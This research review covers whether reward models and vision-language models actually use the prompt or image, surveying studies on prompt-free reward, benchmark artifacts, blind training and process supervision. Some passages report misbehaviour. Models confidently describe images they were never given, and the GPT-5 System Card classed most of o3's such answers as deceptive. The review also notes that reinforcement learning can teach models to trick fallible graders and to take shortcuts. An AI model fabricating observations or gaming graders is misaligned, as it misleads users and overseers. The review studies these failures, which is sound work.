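Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models that score mathematics solutions could still choose good ones without the question. They removed the question from the input of models that normally receive it, without retraining them.

For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of problems. In the last column, the reward model scored each solution with a question that belonged to a different one.

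| Solutions written by | Reward model | No selection | With the question | Without it | With a wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Llama 8B, scores outcomes | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Llama 8B, scores steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

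Without the question, the reward models kept between about 71% and 93% of the benefit of selection. The first two rows are weak evidence, because the solutions were already so good that selection could add only two or three points. On one set of 500 problems, the smallest reward model chose three more correct solutions without the question than with it, probably by chance. The Llama rows leave much more room for a difference, and including the question added 3.0 and 1.9 points there.

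Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on internal consistency, not on whether they answer the question. The last column of their results counts against the stronger claim that reward models ignore the question. A model that did so would select the same solutions whichever question it was given, but giving the models a wrong question removed nearly all the benefit of selection in three of the four rows.

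They also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on grade-school problems. They plot only the size of the changes, not their direction, but scores that depend on the question should change a lot, because a correct solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one. So these reward models did use the question when they had it, although removing it made little difference.

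The most likely reason is that a mathematics solution restates its question. For example, a solution might read, "The bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70, so 12 × 8 − 70 = 26 are left." Someone who sees only this solution can reconstruct the problem and check the arithmetic, but can't check whether the problem specified 12 trays. If the correct number was 18, the solution would be wrong without any visible error.

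Some evidence suggests that models can infer a question from its answer options alone, which reveal much less about it than a written solution does. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets. The models beat the majority guess in 11 of 12 model-dataset pairs, by up to 33 percentage points. They could sometimes infer the question, occasionally matching the original, but this didn't fully explain their accuracy.

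Removing the question therefore hides only some kinds of error. A reward model can still detect an arithmetic error, but not a misreading of the problem, which is the error that matters most for grounding. The loss in the Qwen rows may be small because a strong solver rarely misreads. The weaker Llama solver presumably misreads more often, which would fit the larger loss, though its solutions also had more room for improvement of any kind.

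Xu and colleagues' results also concern only reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct, rather than which response a person would prefer. In open-ended conversation, a good response often doesn't restate the request, and whether it is good depends more on what the user asked for.

### Swapping the prompt under a pair of responses

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, examined a reward model trained on preferences. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset, and again measured the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so on average the reward model scored the same response higher by about the same margin even when neither response had anything to do with the prompt.

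Standard training does little to prevent this. Each pair of responses normally appears with only one prompt, so the training data doesn't include the same pair with the preference reversed. The model can lower its training loss by learning which responses are better in general, as long as features of the responses predict the labels well enough.

Mao and colleagues split the gap into two parts. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

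$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)=\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)+\Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2).$$

The prompt-free part is the same for every prompt, and the prompt-related part is whatever remains. To fix the size of the first part, they require the second to favour neither response on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12.$$

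The average runs over prompts that could plausibly have led to this pair, with more weight on the likelier ones.

Suppose one response explains photosynthesis in a page and the other in a sentence. Two prompts are equally likely, one asking for a detailed explanation and the other for a single sentence. The reward model scores the long response 3 points higher under the first prompt and 1 point higher under the second. The prompt-free gap is then 2, with remainders of +1 and −1. These remainders satisfy the condition because $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27, average to one half.

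| Prompt | Total gap | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part | Chance of preferring the long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain in detail | 3 | 2 | +1 | 95% |
| Explain in one sentence | 1 | 2 | −1 | 73% |

The prompt shifts this reward model's scores in the right direction. When the user asks for one sentence, the model still scores the long response higher because its general bias toward long responses outweighs that shift. If the prompt-free gap were zero, the prompt-related part would have given the right preference both times.

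The prompt-free part isn't always the plain average of the gaps. With three equally likely prompts and gaps of 6, 0 and 0, the average is 2 but the prompt-free part is about 1.1, because the logistic function limits the influence of one extreme gap. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that adding two parts may not suit every reward model, so the values are estimates.

A small reward model quickly learned to prefer longer responses when it was trained on a dataset built so that the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs. As training went on, the prompt-free gap grew for pairs in which the longer response was preferred and shrank for the rest.

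In a second experiment, the researchers added copies of existing pairs with the preference reversed and an instruction in the prompt to justify the reversal. If raters had preferred the longer response, for example, the new prompt asked for the shortest response possible. A model that used the instruction could have learned both preferences, but the prompt-free part of the model's score dominated and came to favour the responses that the original raters had rejected. The model averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs. Both experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, and a larger one might have handled the instructions better.

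The prompt swap is less conclusive than it looks. Mao and colleagues plot the result for one reward model, on data it was trained on, so the model may partly have memorised which responses were preferred. Some of the gap may be justified, because a response full of spelling mistakes or false statements is worse than one without them under almost any prompt. It also isn't obvious what the gap should be when neither response addresses the prompt, as when a question about tax law is paired with two soup recipes.

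Newer work shows that reward models can detect when a response doesn't belong to its prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) kept the response fixed and compared its score under different prompts. The response scored higher under its original prompt than under the alternatives in 94–97% of cases. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the original prompt scored higher than random ones only about 20% of the time, which is chance level. Most of the effect therefore came from the match between prompt and response.

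These findings are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues. Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 5 and 2 under their own prompt, and −3 and −6 under an unrelated one. Both scores fall because the responses are now off topic, but the gap between them, which is all that Bradley-Terry training uses, is still 3 points. A reward model can therefore be good at rejecting irrelevant responses and still rank two relevant ones by general qualities that don't depend on the prompt.

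The more informative test uses prompts that should reverse the preference. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then four prompts that each made a different response the best. One set concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". A terse, formal response fits a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one fits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

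A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. For any two responses, that ranking would be right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so the scorer would get exactly 50% of the comparisons right and find the best of the four 25% of the time. The best results across 24 reward models were 70.0% for comparisons and 49.3% for finding the best response. As a rough guide, a scorer would get 70% of comparisons right if it used the prompt perfectly in 40% of them and ignored it in the rest.

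The reward implied by Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-trained model, was right in 55.4% of comparisons, barely better than ignoring the prompt. A separate reward model from the same family was right in 62.7%. The 55.4% is a poor result for DPO as a way of scoring responses, but it doesn't show that the DPO model ignores prompts when it writes its own responses.

Zhou and Li's test covers style but not evidence, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Some of the supposedly wrong choices may be defensible, so even a perfect reader might not reach 100% accuracy. But every response is the right one for some prompt, so success can't come from judging general quality, as it can on an ordinary benchmark.

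### Formatting cues in RewardBench

Artifacts can also inflate the scores that developers use to choose a reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example in RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the preferred solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A one-line program that looked for the box could pick the preferred solution without reading the problem.

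They also report a problem with a subset of difficult chat prompts, where GPT-4 decided some of the correct labels. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements, whether or not those judgements were right. By 2025 the top models had passed 95% on RewardBench, which made it hard to tell good models apart.

The box shows only that a cue exists. *reWordBench* (2025) tested whether reward models depend on such details by changing the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as rewording them. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, and some fell significantly below chance. Random guessing wouldn't explain the below-chance results, since it would be right about half the time. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), one of the changes swaps the two answer formats in the mathematics questions. A reward model that had learned to look for the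 box would then choose the wrong solution.

The flaws in RewardBench also affect studies that rely on it, including the comparisons by Mao and colleagues. A reward model's score on it may improve because the model uses the prompt better, because it matches the benchmark's formatting better, or both.

### The baseline nobody seems to have published

The next step is to train a classifier on the responses in a current preference dataset, without the prompts, and report how often it predicts the raters' choice. No published study appears to have done this for a dataset such as HelpSteer3. The closest evidence comes from studies of single features of responses.

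Length is the best-documented feature that predicts preference labels without the question. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, other things being equal. When two responses differ only in accuracy, one with a perfect score beats one scored 7 out of 10 in 57% of cases, and one scored 7 beats one scored 3 in 73%. Always choosing the longer response would therefore beat chance, though not by much, and large differences in accuracy matter more to users than length does.

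*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also found that, of the features it examined, length had the strongest association with people's ratings. The association was stronger for longer prompts and for controversial topics, so even with a cue as simple as length, a classifier given only the response would miss part of the association.

Reward models can learn and exaggerate such preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, across several biases, preference models' choices conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. It traces the biases to artifacts in widely used training data and argues that standard training magnifies them.

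A classifier that sees only the responses would probably predict HelpSteer3's preference labels quite well, partly for legitimate reasons. Wang and colleagues asked raters of programming responses to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles, which anyone can judge without the prompt. Raters working in languages other than English had to penalise replies in the wrong language, which they could judge only with the prompt. The two responses to each prompt came from different models in a pool of 17, so a classifier could also gain by recognising the style of the stronger models, which would be a shortcut even if those models usually deserved to win.

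The accuracy of such a classifier would be harder to interpret than the 67% on SNLI, because an NLI label is supposed to depend on the premise, while a preference label may legitimately depend on the response alone. To separate the legitimate part of that accuracy from the rest, researchers would need pairs like Zhou and Li's, in which the better response changes with the prompt. The labels would have to be raters' real choices, though, and the responses would have to differ in evidence as well as style.

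## Whether vision-language training makes models use the image

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each picture into tokens that the model processes along with the question. These models allow a cleaner test of grounding than text-only models do, because researchers can remove the picture without changing the words of the question. A written maths solution, by contrast, restates much of its problem, so a reward model still receives much of that information when the problem is hidden.

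Removing images at test time shows whether a model needs them to answer. Removing them during training, a control known as blind training, shows whether the model's improvement came from them. The two tests can give different results for the same model.

### How researchers score hallucination

Most studies of preference training on images measure hallucination, which here means describing something the image does not show. The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects in the image:

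$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

A model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less, without reading images any better. Suppose a caption names eight objects in a kitchen, including a kettle that isn't there. Its CHAIR$_i$ is 12.5%, and it counts as a complete failure for CHAIR$_s$. A caption that mentions only the table gets a perfect score on both. AMBER, a benchmark whose captioning test has 1,000 images, also reports how many of the objects in each image the model mentions, which helps to reveal when a model is leaving objects out.

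MMHalBench tests models with questions about images instead of caption requests. GPT-4 scores each response from 0 to 6 and marks whether it contains a hallucination. Some questions assume something false about the image, so a model that accepts the assumption will answer incorrectly.

### Preference training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of preference training in *MDPO*. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, each with an image, a question and two responses. They then repeated the training with every image removed. The two trained models scored about the same on MMHalBench, with the model trained without images perhaps slightly ahead.

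If the wording of the responses predicts which one is preferred, the model can lower the DPO loss without using the image. Wang and colleagues call this problem "unconditional preference". Similarly, Mao and colleagues' reward model kept its preferences when they swapped the prompt.

The result is weaker than it first appears, because DPO with images hardly changed the model either:

| Model | MMHalBench score (0–6) | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ | AMBER hallucination rate |
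|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, before | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% |
| Bunny 3B, after DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% |
| LLaVA 7B, before | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA 7B, after DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% |

The image-free version had to match a gain of only 0.17 points on a six-point scale. The comparison suggests that the images contributed little to this training, but it doesn't show that the trained model ignored images when it answered. It also covers only one small model and one benchmark. The same model reached 2.96 when the researchers changed the training objective to make the image matter, so the model and data had room for improvement.

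Nobody appears to have published the same comparison on a newer model, and newer studies offer only indirect evidence. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found that one round of DPO on a model's own responses cut caption hallucination by 3 to 6 CHAIR points without making the model worse at answering questions. The drop alone doesn't show that the model learned from the images, because captions that mention fewer objects can also lower the score.

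Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B, using training examples that included a helpful caption as well as the image. They measured how much the caption strengthened the model's preference for the accurate response. Let $\Delta r$ be the gap between the DPO rewards of the accurate and hallucinated responses. Their measure, contextual preference gain (CPG), is

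$$\mathrm{CPG}=\Delta r_{\text{with caption}}-\Delta r_{\text{without caption}}.$$

If the gap is 3.0 with the caption and 2.9 without it, CPG is only 0.1. After DPO and two related methods, most CPG values were close to zero, and models with higher values hallucinated less. Ko and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves models blind to context. However, a caption mostly repeats what the image shows, so a model that already reads the image well would gain little from it. A low CPG is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also test the model without the image.

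Preference pairs can also train a model to rely less on the image by explicitly rewarding answers that don't follow it. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 pairs that favoured a factually correct answer over one that followed altered visual evidence. The model then relied less on the image when the image and text came in one order, and more on the text when the order was reversed.

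### Blind training with checked answers

The most detailed blind-training experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass a correctness check rather than answers that raters prefer. These experiments can't show what raters would reward, but if a model fails to learn from the images, rater error can't be the reason.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They ran four versions that differed only in what accompanied each training question, with three runs of each. The untrained model answered 17.5% of the test questions correctly with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table gives each version's average gain over those scores:

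| Training questions came with | Gain when tested with diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% | 3.6 points |
| A caption of the diagram | 17.1 points | 72% | 3.7 points |
| No image | 13.7 points | 57% | 4.4 points |
| A blank gray image | 12.5 points | 52% | 3.2 points |

More than half of the improvement therefore required no visual information during training. The share was larger at 7 billion parameters, where training with real diagrams raised accuracy from 23.5% to 48.3% and training with gray images raised it to 42.8%, or 78% of the gain. The 78% figure comes from one run of each version and has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 92%.

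Learning to state answers in a form the checker could read can explain at most part of the improvement from blind training. The untrained 3B model failed to give a readable answer on 104 of the 601 test questions, but on the other 497, the two blind versions still achieved 51% and 54% of the gain from training with real diagrams.

The two tests need separate names because models trained without diagrams still relied on them at test time, as the last column of the table shows. Most of their gain disappeared when the researchers took the diagrams away. A model could practise algebra or recall more theorems during blind training, then apply those skills to diagrams it could already partly read. Its answers would then be grounded, even though it had learned nothing from training images. A large blind gain shows that an improvement did not come from training images, but it does not prove that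 the model used a shortcut.

*Magistral* (2025) reports that the French company Mistral used reinforcement learning on text problems alone to train models that could already read images, and their scores on image benchmarks rose. Scores increased by 5%, to 70%, on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and by 12%, to 52.1%, on the more visual version of its successor, MMMU-Pro. The largest improvements came on science questions that require textual reasoning, as one would expect if a general reasoning skill had carried over.

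### Which visual skills improve

Overall accuracy combines several abilities, so Ye and colleagues also tested visual skills separately. Each test item asked the same question about two images that differed in one fact. For example, a point might have an x-coordinate of 2 in one image and 5 in the other. The model earned credit only if it got both images right, so a model that gave the same answer for both would score zero.

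In one task, a mark showed where to look, and the model had to read the value there. Training the 3B model on real diagrams raised its score by 14.3 points, and training it on gray images raised it by 13.8. In a harder task, the question named a point, and the model had to find it on the plot before reading its coordinate. Ye and colleagues use this task as their main measure of grounding. Training on real diagrams raised the score by only 1.8 points, which they found statistically equivalent to no change, while training on gray images lowered it by 2.8.

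The larger, 7B model did slightly better. Training on real diagrams raised its grounding score by 3.5 points, and by 3.8 on a second set of newly generated pairs. Training on gray images changed the scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The 7B model therefore seems to have learned a little from the diagrams, even though gray-image training could produce most of its benchmark gain.

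Longer training had a worse effect on the 3B model. In two runs of 400 steps, with real diagrams throughout, its benchmark score rose sharply while its grounding score eventually fell below its starting level:

| Training step | Benchmark, run 1 | Benchmark, run 2 | Grounding, run 1 | Grounding, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
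| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

A developer who watched only the benchmark would see a large improvement and miss the loss of grounding. But the loss is modest, at about 29 of the 600 pairs in the first run and 25 in the second. Benchmark accuracy also fell after step 200, so some of the damage may come from training too long on a single dataset. Overtraining can't easily explain the whole pattern, because between steps 100 and 400 the benchmark score rose slightly while grounding fell by 7.0 and 5.2 points.

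The cause remains uncertain. The long runs also trained the vision encoder, which the shorter runs left unchanged, and they used different data filtering and a different reward, so Ye and colleagues don't attribute the result to any single factor. They also ran no blind version of the same length, which would have shown whether the model loses grounding faster when the images are missing.

Each of the three shorter gray-image runs failed 45 to 51 grounding pairs that the untrained model had solved, and many of these pairs were the same across runs. On 40 images from those pairs, all three runs were wrong, and on 39 of the 40 they gave the same wrong answer. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so misleading training images can't be the reason for them.

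In 14 of the 39 cases, the models answered 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. Geometry problems usually ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so training may have discouraged negative answers. That would be a shortcut learned from the typical answers in the training set. This is only one possible explanation, and it doesn't fit many of the other errors.

### Moving a problem from text into the picture

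Another way to test whether models use images is to move information into the picture gradually. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, wrote four versions of each of 1,000 physics problems. The physics and the correct answer stay the same, and only the place where the model finds the information changes. The table shows average accuracy across 15 models and the results for three of the strongest:

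| What the picture contains | Average | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: nothing, all in text | 49.2% | 67.4% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 54.0% |
| Level 2: the structure, such as a circuit's layout | 46.1% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 72.0% | 58.5% |
| Level 3: the structure, values and labels | 38.7% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Level 4: the whole problem, partly handwritten | 35.8% | 53.0% | 46.5% | 66.5% | 56.0% |

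The largest average drop came between Levels 2 and 3, when models had to read values from the diagram and match them to the right objects. The 100 Chinese high-school students did slightly better with diagrams than without. Claude, Gemini and the students worked on a subset of 200 problems, so small differences between columns mean little. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the table.

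These drops show that the models read diagrams less reliably than text, but not that they ignored the diagrams. GPT-5.4 solved the diagram versions of 64.8% of the Level 4 problems it had solved as text. Some of the loss would occur even if the problems were repeated as text, since a model that solves a hard problem once may fail on a second attempt.

Xiang and colleagues then asked whether RLVR would help. They took about 8,000 physics problems that GPT-5 mini had judged impossible to solve without the image and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them, once with the real images and once with black ones. The model trained on black images did no worse on this test. Level 1 accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.3% with real images and to 20.9% with black ones, and Level 4 accuracy rose from 6.4% to 10.8% with real images and to 13.0% with black ones.

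The accuracy gap between Levels 1 and 4 grew from 3.5 percentage points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training, but accuracy also roughly doubled at every level. In relative terms, the model's difficulty with pictures changed only a little. Level 4 accuracy was 65% of Level 1 accuracy before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that training made the model much more dependent on text.

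Results on other benchmarks varied. Real images clearly helped Qwen3-VL-4B on PhyX and OlympiadBench, which both include physics problems. On the two maths benchmarks, blind training often produced much of the normal gain and sometimes matched or exceeded it. These comparisons use each run's best validation score, which tends to overstate the performance of runs whose scores fluctuate more.

To find out what models had learned from blind training, Xiang and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of text from the training questions. The gain on MathVerse, a visual maths benchmark, fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a set of school maths problems, the gain fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. They conclude that blind training relies on clues left in the text.

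The models certainly learned from the text, but deleting it also removes the problem itself, so the experiment can't distinguish tricks for guessing answers from useful practice in setting up equations. Deleting text more selectively gives better evidence. In maths, removing the answer options noticeably reduced the gains, which suggests that guessing from the options played a part. In physics, no single kind of text accounted for the effect.

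Blacking out anywhere from 10% to 90% of the training images produced no steady trend, so the gains don't depend on a special effect of training with every image blacked out. Learning the answer format doesn't explain them either. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had mostly learned the format, normal training still added 21.2 points on MMK12 and blind training added 19.1. The gap was wider on MathVerse, where normal training added 9.6 points and blind training added 3.9.

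### Frontier models and missing images

Outside researchers can't retrain frontier models with blank images, but they can remove the images from a test and check whether the model answers anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test using CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI removed every chart and classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* gives o3's figure as 86.7% and describes the failures as confident answers about images that did not exist.

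The reward may explain much of the difference between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI removed important content, sometimes an image, from some training requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete the task. It also acknowledged that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders. But OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, and it trained GPT-5 on the kind of failure being tested. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the reward, and it provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 reads a chart more carefully when one is present.

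*MIRAGE* reports much worse results from a broader test. The researchers wrote 200 questions about absent images, covering 20 areas from medicine to street scenes, and gave the models no extra instructions. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those developers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

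These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's 9%, but OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 on charts, while the *MIRAGE* tests covered many more kinds of image and included models set to do little or no reasoning. The results may differ because GPT-5's training to admit missing information didn't carry over to other kinds of request, or because reasoning helps a model notice that an image is missing, but neither test can show which explanation is right.

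The wording of the prompt also affects the results of a missing-image test. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when it was given only the question. Researchers who look for questions answerable from text by telling models to guess may therefore miss some.

Raw comparisons with and without images can also mislead in the other direction, because they give credit for lucky guesses. The earlier *MIRAGE* finding that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images has this problem. Ye and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the score expected from chance:

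$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{\text{accuracy without image}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with image}-\text{chance}}.$$

On BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, the untrained 3B model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, keeping 83% of its accuracy. Chance alone would give 37.7%, however, and the model kept only 27% of its accuracy above chance. On MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, it kept almost the same share of its total accuracy, 85%, but 66% of its accuracy above chance, so MathVerse offers far more opportunity to answer from the text.

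### Whether longer reasoning weakens grounding

A model that describes an image it was never given may still use a real one, so studies that provide the image test grounding more directly. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL models with eight vision-language models trained from them to reason at length. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five benchmarks of visual perception. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

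On four of the benchmarks, the original models did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models that had SFT first did worst. This suggests that imitating written reasoning may do more harm than the reward itself. On the researchers' own benchmark, the four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% on perception questions, compared with 57.5% for the two that had SFT first. But the pattern didn't hold among the 3B models, where the one with SFT scored 50.6%, between the other two at 48.7% and 52.8%.

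The models also came from different developers and used different data. Liu and colleagues did no controlled retraining and describe their conclusions about training data as observational. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) offers a more favourable view of SFT, based on problems that present the same information as text or as a diagram. After strong SFT on text, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved perception. Without that SFT, reinforcement learning modestly improved both kinds of reasoning. Poor-quality SFT with images did damage that reinforcement learning only partly repaired.

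Liu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning draws a model's attention away from the image. They found that the reasoning models gave less weight to image tokens and more to the instructions, and that this shift grew as the reasoning got longer. But attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer. The models also did worse on both perception and reasoning when given an empty reasoning section, so some reasoning helped them use the image. Perception questions tended to need less reasoning than maths problems.

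### The signal, the data or the base model

Some reliance on text comes from the model that developers start with. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B, which they had not trained, on ordinary open-ended questions. Without the images, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy and InternVL3 kept 48%. Both scored zero without images on the paired grounding task, where the text alone was much less help. Both models had already been through their developers' own training, so these results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier rewards.

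*MIRAGE* proposes that the problem begins when developers train a language model to answer questions about images. The model has already learned from text how such questions are usually answered, so it may infer the answer from the wording before it learns to use the image. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it and call for controlled training experiments.

The training signal can worsen or correct a model's tendency to answer without using the image. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read the diagram or guessed, and a reward for always answering may encourage a model to invent an image. Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that something was missing probably helped, although the evidence comes from comparing two very different models.

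The effect of training data is clearest because researchers have varied the data while keeping the reward the same. When Ye and colleagues built questions that required the image, training a model on them without the images produced almost none of the gain that training with the images did. In many existing datasets, the image is far less necessary. In *MIRAGE*, a small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays outscored radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

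Preference data can create the same problem even when its labels are reasonable. Li and colleagues trained a small reward model to prefer captions written by people over a model's captions of the same images. The reward model scored 36%, below chance, on a benchmark for reward models, and when choosing among new captions, it tended to select ones with more hallucinations. The human and model captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, so the reward model could learn to tell them apart without using the image.

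## Process supervision as a remedy

Process supervision bases the training signal on the steps or reasons behind an answer, so a bad step can lower the model's reward even when the answer is right. This should weaken the incentive to guess, but only if the checker can detect bad steps and the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

### From step labels to a score

Developers usually have the model write each step of a solution on its own line. Raters label the steps, and the developers train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the PRM's estimate that step $x_t$ is correct as

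$$p_t=\mathrm{PRM}\big([q,\,x_{1:t-1}],\,x_t\big),$$

where $q$ is the question and $x_{1:t-1}$ stands for the earlier steps. To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores, usually by multiplying them or by taking the lowest.

Suppose a coach sets off with 48 passengers. A quarter of them get off at the first stop, and 6 people get on at the second. The number on board is then 48 − 12 + 6 = 42. A model might reach that number as follows (the scores are invented):

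| Step | What the model writes | Verdict | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter of 48 is 18, so 18 people get off | Wrong: a quarter of 48 is 12 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 48 − 18 = 30 people remain | Correct subtraction from a wrong number | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12 people get on, and 30 + 12 = 42 | Wrong: 6 people get on | 0.10 |

The first mistake takes six too many people off the coach and the second puts six too many on, so they cancel out and the final answer is right. Checking only the final answer would give this solution full reward. Multiplying its step scores gives 0.0025, while a correct solution with three steps scored at 0.97 each would get about 0.91.

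The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but the step misstates the question. A reward model might miss this mistake if it scores solutions almost as well without seeing the question, as the models Xu and colleagues tested did.

How solutions rank also depends on how developers combine the step scores. Multiplying them penalises longer solutions. Thirty steps at 0.98 each give 0.55, while a four-step solution with three steps at 0.99 and a doubtful one at 0.60 gives 0.58. Taking the lowest step score instead would put the longer solution far ahead, at 0.98 against 0.60.

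### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, they gave the model five worked examples, had it generate solutions to many problems, and trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision without a reward model, they trained it to imitate complete human-written solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model (PRM).

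At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. The reasoning error is the share of solutions with right answers that contain at least one faulty step. The researchers estimated it by having people check 200 solutions per method.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
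| Outcome training | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome training | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome training | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
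| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With voting, outcome training and imitation produced nearly the same number of wrong answers, but faulty reasoning was much more common after outcome training. The researchers didn't measure the model's reasoning error before training, so this doesn't show that outcome training made the reasoning worse. Adding outcome training to a model that had already learned by imitation raised the reasoning error only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

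The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) did almost as well as the process-supervised one (PRM), although its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77%. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier for the ORM than working out the answer. This supports the selection argument, since outcome labels alone produced a fairly good judge of reasoning. But Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The comparison also understates the difference between the two kinds of label, since the PRM started from the ORM's weights and added only 1,560 labelled solutions.

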